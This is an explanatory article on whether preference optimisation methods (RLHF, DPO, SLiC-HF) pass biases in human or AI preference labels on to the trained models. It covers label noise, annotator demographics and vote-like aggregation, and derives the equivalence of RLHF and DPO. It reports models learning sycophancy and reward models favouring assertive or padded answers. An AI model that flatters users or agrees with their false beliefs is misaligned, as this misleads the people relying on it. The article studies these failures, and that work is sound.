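# Do DPO, SLiC and other preference optimisation methods inherit the biases of human feedback?

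## The claim and the training methods it concerns

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. The judgements come from paid annotators, users or other language models. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to write answers that the separate model scores highly. Two 2023 papers proposed simpler methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF), which need no reinforcement learning and can train the language model directly on the judgements.

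People who compare answers have biases that developers don't want a model to learn. They may prefer a long answer to an equally good short one, or an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. A common claim is that these biases reach the trained model whichever method the developer uses, because all the methods learn from the same judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), which presents a variant of DPO, makes an early version of this claim in its ethics section. It says that a reward function can pick up unwanted biases from its dataset and that fine-tuning can then carry them into the model's text. It expresses hope that less biased reward functions and more inclusive ways of collecting feedback will help. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also warns that biases in preference data "can easily be passed to the final model".

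### From raw text to preference pairs

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers, and the fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts.

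Writing a good answer takes time, and most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the next step is to collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to one prompt and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Each pair is stored as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. This record is called a preference pair, and its label marks which answer was preferred. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the labels were informative but far from unanimous.

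### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF does not train the language model on the pairs themselves. Developers use the pairs to fit a reward model, $r(x, y)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number. To connect numbers with choices they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose between two options:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

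If two answers have equal scores, labellers should be equally likely to pick either. If one answer leads by one point, they should pick it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won, $y_l$ for the one that lost and $D$ for the dataset. The reward-model loss is

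$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all pairs. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the response the labeller preferred scores far higher than the other. When the scores are in the wrong order, the pair adds more the wider the gap. The formula includes nothing else, so a reward model that predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible has reached the goal of this stage, whatever the labellers' reasons were.

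The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a frozen copy of the same model stays beside it as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

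The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the divergence, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, then average over the policy's answers. For an answer that is now ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. A small β keeps the penalty low and so allows the policy to change a lot.

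Developers accept this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones labellers compared. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty often produce nonsense. The classic algorithm for maximising reward under this penalty is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a loop in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so whatever the policy learned about human preference at this stage came through the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues described the resulting model, InstructGPT, as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their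 labellers and researchers.

### DPO and SLiC-HF

RLHF is cumbersome because it needs several large models at once and the policy has to keep generating new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO to avoid this. DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs with a logistic loss of the same form as the reward-model loss above, except that an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's. This score, called the implicit reward, makes a separate reward model unnecessary. They show by a change of variables that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as RLHF. In their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

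In the same month, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) at Google published *SLiC-HF*. Their method uses a hinge loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other until the gap reaches a set margin, and a second term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. The direct variant trains on the human pairs as they stand. The sample-and-rank variant first trains a ranking or reward model on those pairs, then has the SFT model write eight new candidates per prompt and trains on the winners and losers that the ranking or reward model picks. Neither variant uses reinforcement learning, but sample-and-rank still relies on a learned model of human preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred a sample-and-rank model of 770 million parameters to an earlier PPO model of six billion in 66 per cent of comparisons. Its summaries were somewhat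 longer, though, and among summaries of similar length the two models did about equally well.

### Where the methods stand in published recipes

Recent open training recipes use DPO or a related method where RLHF was once used, then add reinforcement learning for a different purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. After pre-training, the models go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The rewards in the last stage come largely from automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or running tests on a program, while a language model judges open-ended chat. This stage has no KL penalty. The institute's previous generation, OLMo 2, followed the recipe of Tülu 3, another open model. *OLMo-Detect*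 (2026) summarises that recipe as SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a fixed rule rather than a learned reward model. A third open project, SmolLM3, uses APO for its preference stage, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). None of the three projects uses SLiC-HF for its preference stage, though commercial laboratories may do otherwise.

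In these recipes, models have also largely replaced people as the source of feedback. For most of the Olmo 3 preference data, nobody compared two answers. Ettinger and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write the preferred answer and a much smaller and weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected answer. They reasoned that a pair's value depends mainly on the difference in quality between its answers and less on how good either answer is. A GPT model judged additional pairs.

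A preference label can be biased even if no biased person produced it. If the label depends only on which of two models wrote the answer, any consistent difference between the models' answers predicts the label as well as quality does. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that pairs from only two generators can build such biases into a whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a case from the OLMo and Tülu families in which models learned sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, from preference data that looked neutral. The claim therefore concerns preference labels in general, of which human labels are the original and best-studied kind.

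### What a label leaves out

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and a labeller compares two answers. The first is one line giving the times, seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. The second also includes advice to cool the egg in cold water so that the yolk stops cooking, and three sentences of pleasantries about breakfast. The labeller picks the second, longer answer.

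The labeller may have preferred the winning response because its tip about cold water was useful, because they were in a hurry and mistook length for care, or because they like a friendly tone. The dataset records only the prompt, the winner and the loser, so the entry is the same whatever the reason.

In a toy reward model, an answer gets $a$ points for containing the useful tip and $b$ points for being long. The longer answer has both features and the shorter has neither, so their scores differ by $a + b$. If three in four labellers choose the longer answer, the loss is lowest when $a + b$ equals the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1. The loss is therefore the same whether $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$ or $a = 0$ and $b = 1.1$. But the two settings give different results on a new prompt where the long answer contains only padding. The first gives no points for the padding, while the second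 predicts that people will prefer the padded answer three times in four.

More varied data can settle part of this. The developer might add pairs in which the longer answer has padding but no tip. If labellers split evenly on those pairs, $b$ falls to zero and the confusion is resolved. But labellers may still choose the padded answer, in which case $b$ stays positive and the reward model describes their preference correctly. More labels of the same kind cannot determine whether the developer should correct that preference or respect it. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data.

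A label also omits how much better the winner was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always rate one kind of action at 1. Another kind is worth 10, but they rate it at 10 only 40 per cent of the time and at 0 otherwise. Its average rating is 4, but it loses most comparisons with the first kind.

### The argument in four premises

The case for saying that every method inherits the bias of its labels rests on four premises.

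1. Preference labels depart systematically from what developers want.
2. Every preference optimisation method takes its training target from the labels.
3. Real training comes close enough to that target for the biases to appear in finished models.
4. No change of loss function can tell bias from quality without information from outside the labels.

If all four hold, changing the algorithm does not remove the problem.

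The least controversial of these is that labels depart from developers' aims. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model learns what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that models of human preference sometimes score a sycophantic answer above a more truthful one. Some of the gap can be deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

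DPO and direct SLiC-HF depend on preference labels almost by construction, because their losses are computed on the labelled pairs themselves. RLHF and sample-and-rank depend on the labels indirectly, through a judge model learned from them. The reference model or its equivalent also influences the result by pulling the policy back towards its starting point. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based checker does not depend on preference labels, because the reward comes from a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests.

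The argument is most open to challenge on the empirical question of whether biases show up in finished models, because training runs are finite and the policy starts with tendencies of its own. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if a learned reward is on average higher for answers that endorse a user's false belief than for answers that correct it, even light optimisation makes endorsement more frequent. They add that optimisation amplifies this bias but does not create it, and that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never, or almost always, agrees. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open model families before and after the preference stage, using three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was already at least 92 per cent of the later score, and preference training raised the score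 in only four. This counts against the view that preference labels are the main source of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence on whether models inherit bias from the labels, because it compares each model with its earlier version, not with an otherwise identical model trained on unbiased labels.

The premise about loss functions follows from the egg example. A loss that receives only the pairs cannot distinguish a labeller's bias towards length from the labeller's ability to recognise substance, because both appear only as patterns in which response wins. A developer can add a length penalty, which may work well, but the judgement that length is not quality then comes from the developer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes as a standard for preference data that no spurious feature should help to predict the label, but someone still has to decide which features are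 spurious.

### A weak reading and a strong one

"Inherit" can mean two things here, which are easily confused. The weak claim is that each method, trained on biased labels, produces a policy with more of the trait favoured by the bias than it would if the same pairs had unbiased labels. The strong claim adds that the increase is the same for every method, so the choice between PPO, DPO and SLiC-HF makes no difference to how biased the model becomes.

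The four premises support only the weak reading. They do not establish how far each method moves the policy, whether it trains on the policy's own new answers or a fixed set of old ones, or how a learned judge changes the bias. A learned judge can introduce considerable distortion. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared trained preference models with people on features such as verbosity and flattery, and found that the features correlated at 0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with human ones. A method that optimises strongly against such a judge could produce a policy with more bias than its labellers had.

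If DPO added half as much length as PPO when trained on the same pairs, the strong reading would be false, but the weak one would be unaffected. Refuting the weak reading would require a method that uses no length penalty or other hint about which feature to distrust, yet adds no length when trained on labels that favour it.

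## Bias, noise and disagreement in human preference labels

The argument's first premise is that preference labels depart systematically from what developers want. Labels can also be inconsistent because labellers lose concentration and click the wrong answer, or because people with different needs sincerely prefer different answers. Neither of these is bias, and each affects training differently.

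To tell bias, noise and disagreement apart, a developer needs to decide what a label should record. This target might be which answer is more accurate, which one the person asking would choose after checking the facts, or which one most users of a product would like. Noise is error relative to the target that has no consistent direction. Bias is error that leans the same way whenever a particular trait or kind of labeller is present, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it. Disagreement is a difference in what people want, and it can exist even if every labeller reports their own preference perfectly.

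### Random flips and systematic tilts

Suppose 70 per cent of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, and 20 per cent of labels flip at random, whichever answer they favoured. A wins 56 per cent of comparisons through labels that stayed put (0.8 × 0.7) and another 6 per cent through labels that should have gone to B (0.2 × 0.3), which makes 62 per cent in all. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the general rule. If $p$ is the true share that prefers A and $\eta$ is the flip rate, the observed share is

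$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the answer that most people prefer still wins most comparisons, and more data recovers the order. With 25 such labels, the majority favours A about 89 per cent of the time, and with 101 labels, about 99 per cent. Developers seldom collect that many labels for one pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs. Random flips are unrelated to any feature of the answers, so they mostly cancel out over a large dataset.

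Random label flips shrink the score gap between two answers, even when the reward model still ranks them correctly. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped, a 70 per cent preference appears in the data as 62 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reduces the gap from about 0.85 to about 0.49. A developer who knows the flip rate can work out the original preference rate from the observed one, and Wang and colleagues build corrected losses on this idea.

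Now suppose that A is short and B is long, and that some labellers who would choose A on reflection pick B because it looks more thorough. If 30 per cent of the labels that should go to A go to B, and none move the other way, A wins only 49 per cent of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7). The share of wrong labels has risen only from 20 to 21 per cent, but B now comes out ahead, and a million more labels would only give a more precise estimate of 49 per cent. If this happens across the dataset, the errors correlate with length, and a reward model that predicts the labels well has to reward length.

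Research on noisy labels does not always distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy, and name ignorance, carelessness and social bias as causes. They model all three with a single flip rate that is the same in both directions. This is reasonable for carelessness, but a social bias would flip labels mostly one way. They also assume that one answer in each pair is preferable with certainty, which excludes honest disagreement.

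Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study a purer case of random error. Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and some users click without reading. Cai and Li model inattention as shifting a user's choices towards 50/50. If a user attends to 60 per cent of comparisons and guesses on the rest, a true preference of 70 per cent again appears as 62 per cent. They propose identifying inattentive users by taking the two answers from models of different strength and checking how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. This should catch users who click at random, but it would probably miss a user who always picks the longer answer, because that user would look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more.

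How often labellers agree is not enough to determine how much of a dataset is error. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites agreement rates of 63 per cent among Anthropic's annotators and 73 per cent among OpenAI's. A rate of 63 per cent would arise if everyone shared the same preferences and about a quarter of labels were flipped at random, but also if nobody made a mistake and people split about 75 to 25 on every pair.

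Asking the same person twice is more informative, since a careless labeller will often change their answer and a person with a firm preference will usually repeat it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue for building such checks into preference data. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never thought about, or changed their choice when the wording changed. They call a response with no preference behind it a "non-attitude", and a preference formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant a "constructed preference". They accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about value-laden judgements such as whether an answer is harmful.

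They also found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out, which makes error harder to distinguish from bias. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, because removing a few annotators can change a close majority. But if inconsistent annotators also lean one way, a developer can't assume that a larger sample will average out their errors.

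### When a preference is a bias and when it is a taste

If a reader likes long answers and the target is that reader's own satisfaction, as it might be for a personal assistant, the labels are accurate and the preference is a matter of taste. If the target is what users in general want, and most want brevity, the reader disagrees with the majority, and the labels become biased only if the pool contains too many such readers. The reader may instead want a careful answer and take length as a sign of care, in which case the labels can be biased even by the reader's own standards. One way to check is to point out that the extra paragraphs repeat the first one and see whether the reader still prefers the longer answer.

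When a confident answer is correct, a labeller who prefers it to a hedged answer with the same content may be choosing well, since a reader who needs to act is better off without needless doubt. As with length in the egg example, a developer can therefore detect a bias towards confidence only with pairs in which the more confident answer is the less correct one.

Disagreement between populations becomes label bias when the annotators represent only one population and the target includes others. If all the annotators come from one country and the product has users worldwide, even sincere, careful labels will differ systematically from the target, and hiring another thousand annotators from that country won't help. The same labels may need no correction if the product serves only that country.

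A preference for a trait is a taste if the trait is part of the target. It is a bias if labellers treat the trait as a sign of something else, such as accuracy, and are misled. Labels are also biased if they give some people's tastes more weight than the target does.

The developer usually decides the target, often without writing it down, though instructions to labellers specify part of it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference, and averaging their answers mixes two different measurements. Clearer instructions would help more. Evidence can show that labellers overlook false statements, but the developer has to decide whether to treat their enjoyment of a friendly tone as a bias.

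### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Factual accuracy is a good test of the premise because people can check it independently of labellers' preferences. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the most direct study of this kind in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, along with human-written reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error, including false statements, refusals, repetition and inconsistency with the request. A separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The experiment covered 900 outputs and 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

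Hosking and colleagues then used a lasso regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Lasso sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, and six of the ten kinds of error kept some weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four kinds, including harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs, so their zero weights don't show that raters are indifferent to them.

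Factual errors may have a low weight because raters noticed them and didn't mind, or because raters missed them. The regression cannot separate these explanations, because the error marks also came from crowdworkers, who may have missed the same errors. There were signs that these crowdworkers found the task hard. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses to different prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

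A second experiment tested whether tone affects what crowdworkers notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority and persuasion. Two further instructions made the language simpler or more complex. The experiment covered 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error. The figures below show the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

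| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers rated the assertive answers as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least, but the researchers found the opposite when they checked the answers themselves. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. If they divided the 300 examples evenly among the five versions, each figure in the last column is based on only about 60 answers, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is uncertain. The 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is much harder to attribute to chance. If the labels are meant to measure accuracy, this gap is label bias, because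 adding more crowdworkers of the same kind would have made the estimate of about 2 per cent more precise without correcting it.

Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and, less strongly, with the complexity of the language (0.53). The first correlation could mean that raters reward assertiveness, or that good answers tend to sound more assured. The hidden instructions provide some support for the first explanation, because answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality ratings and those written under the assertive one scored slightly above the baseline. But the cautious instruction also changed the content, so tone may not be the only reason for the lower ratings.

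Hosking and colleagues also offer weak evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on fresh answers from the model itself, was more assertive than the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without generating fresh answers during training, was among the least assertive. But the two models also differ in size, training data and developer, and both learned from human preferences. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and suggest repeating it with equivalent base models. They also note that they analysed only the annotation process, and that reward models and learning algorithms may add other biases. The study therefore supports the premise that human preference labels are biased, but does not show how much of that bias each training method passes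 on.

### What happens when developers pool people who disagree

Preference datasets usually combine labels from many people, and the reward model receives no information about who chose what. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, income, mood or reading of the instructions. A reward model must still give each answer one score, so it has to combine conflicting preferences.

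They prove that it does so by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule under which a candidate earns points for every rival it beats. For an answer $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers, the count is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all labels, pooled over everyone, that favour $a$ over $b$. This is the average probability that $a$ wins a comparison. The theorem is that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts. It assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, and pairs that the developer draws evenly from all the possible answers.

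Suppose the egg question from earlier has three candidate answers. The short one gives the boiling times, the second adds the tip about cold water, and the third adds padding as well. Suppose also that labellers make no mistakes, and that 60 per cent of them want brevity and rank the answers in that order. The other 40 per cent want detail, so they rank the answer with the tip first, the padded answer second and the short one last. Each row of the table shows how often an answer beats the others.

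| Answer | Against short | Against tip | Against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With tip | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each rival with a 60 per cent majority, but the answer with the tip has the highest average and so receives the highest score. This is a good result if the target is an answer that nobody ranks last, but a systematic error if the target is the majority's favourite, even though no labeller made a mistake. The outcome also depends on which answers the developer puts forward, since the short answer would win if the padded one were left out.

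Pooling also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions, where most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain ten, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but the answer that leaves it out wins 80 per cent of comparisons. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

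Random error is the benign case in the same framework. If the hidden variation is independent from one answer to the next, has the same distribution for every answer and meets a mild technical condition, the fitted scores rank answers by their average benefit. The same-distribution condition fails when hidden context affects some answers more than others, as income does with the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines one set of labels in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with another in which they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each set separately and on both together. On prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards, the model trained on helpfulness labels scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model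 trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1 per cent for the combined model. Merging the answers to two different questions would cause this problem even if the annotators had followed their instructions faithfully.

### Who labels, and which answers they see

If pooled labels amount to a vote, the result depends on who the annotators are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the annotators behind Anthropic's early preference data as entirely US-based and 68 per cent White. About 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say only that outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers. Other annotator pools are smaller. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used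 safety dataset.

The mix of annotators can also vary by task within one dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, annotators in India account for 19.9 per cent of the coding portion but 2.8 per cent of the general one. A model trained on the whole dataset would learn about code and conversation from noticeably different groups of people.

Differences between annotator pools matter for training only if the groups label differently and the model learns the difference. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were 27 per cent higher among conservatives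 than among liberals, and 44 per cent higher among Black participants than among White participants.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Feedback from women produced less toxic models than feedback from men. Feedback from liberal and White participants produced more emotionally aware models than feedback from conservative and Black participants, respectively. The differences were about three to five percentage points, averaged over seven base models. In each contrast, feedback from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the larger measured improvement. The experiment changed only the source of the labels, so it gives fairly direct evidence that a policy can inherit a group's leanings through DPO. However, the effects are modest, the topic was chosen to divide people, and GPT-4o-mini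 scored the results. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with each other.

The method of combining conflicting ratings made a larger difference. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only the items on which all raters agreed. The extra training data from keeping every rating can't fully explain its advantage, since averaging the ratings for each item did almost as well, at 0.229. A majority vote discards the minority's view and the strength of each rater's judgement.

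Annotators' judgements do not always differ by demographic group. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten annotators to choose the better action in each of many everyday scenarios. All the demographic groups recorded chose actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. Similar averages can hide disagreement on individual scenarios, but the result is a reason not to assume that a narrow pool of annotators distorts every kind of judgement.

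A broad pool of labellers can also fall short if the answers they choose between are alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which responses to everyday prompts they preferred, and compared the results with the output of 21 language models. People varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and in how much weight they gave to security or self-expression. The models' English answers tended to be secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. For 60 to 80 per cent of prompts, four answers sampled from a model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security, so a labeller who wanted such an answer could not record that preference.

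Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each of these values, using a GPT-4o judge to pick the answer that expressed the value better. With ordinary sampled answers, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO all produced results close to chance when the same judge compared the trained models with the originals. When they instead prompted a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the trained models won around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so the improvement came from the answers it chose between.

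Models like the judge in that experiment are replacing human labellers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* observes that synthetic labels move decisions about alignment from the people who contribute data to the judge model and whoever writes its prompt. A judge model can be made to return the same verdict on a pair every time, which would remove random error but leave any preference for length or confidence unchanged.

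## Why RLHF and DPO respond alike to a biased label

RLHF and DPO train a model by very different procedures, but in theory they have the same optimal policy, so a bias in the labels changes the result of both in the same way. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and real training can depart from it when its assumptions don't hold.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and a fixed reward function $r$. The RLHF objective is the average reward of the policy's answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Assume that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, and that the reference model gives every answer some probability, however small. The best policy is then

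$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

An answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

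$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Putting this expression into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximises the objective. A real language model has a limited number of parameters and PPO runs for a limited time, so training only approximates this solution. Shapira and colleagues expect the approximation to be good when training runs close to convergence and the model is flexible enough.

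### From the best policy to the DPO loss

The equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on it. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

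$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi$ that the developer can train, and to look for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

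The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $r$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some implicit reward plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so DPO does not search a smaller space than RLHF.

The best reward model and the best DPO policy therefore correspond exactly, provided that both methods use the same pairs, reference model and β, both models are flexible enough, and a best fit exists. This holds even if labellers disagree in ways that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent, because both methods then fit the same wrong model to the same data and end up with the same scores. No best fit exists when one answer wins every comparison, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens.

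The derivation doesn't depend on the labels being correct. DPO's optimum is the policy that RLHF would reach by maximising whichever reward function best fits the labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same reasoning to labels from AI judges. They note that DPO and PPO have the same objective under the Bradley-Terry model, and that a DPO loss computed from a judge's labels is biased if the judge's preferences differ from people's. Their correction needs a separate set of human labels to estimate the difference.

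### How a biased pair moves the policy

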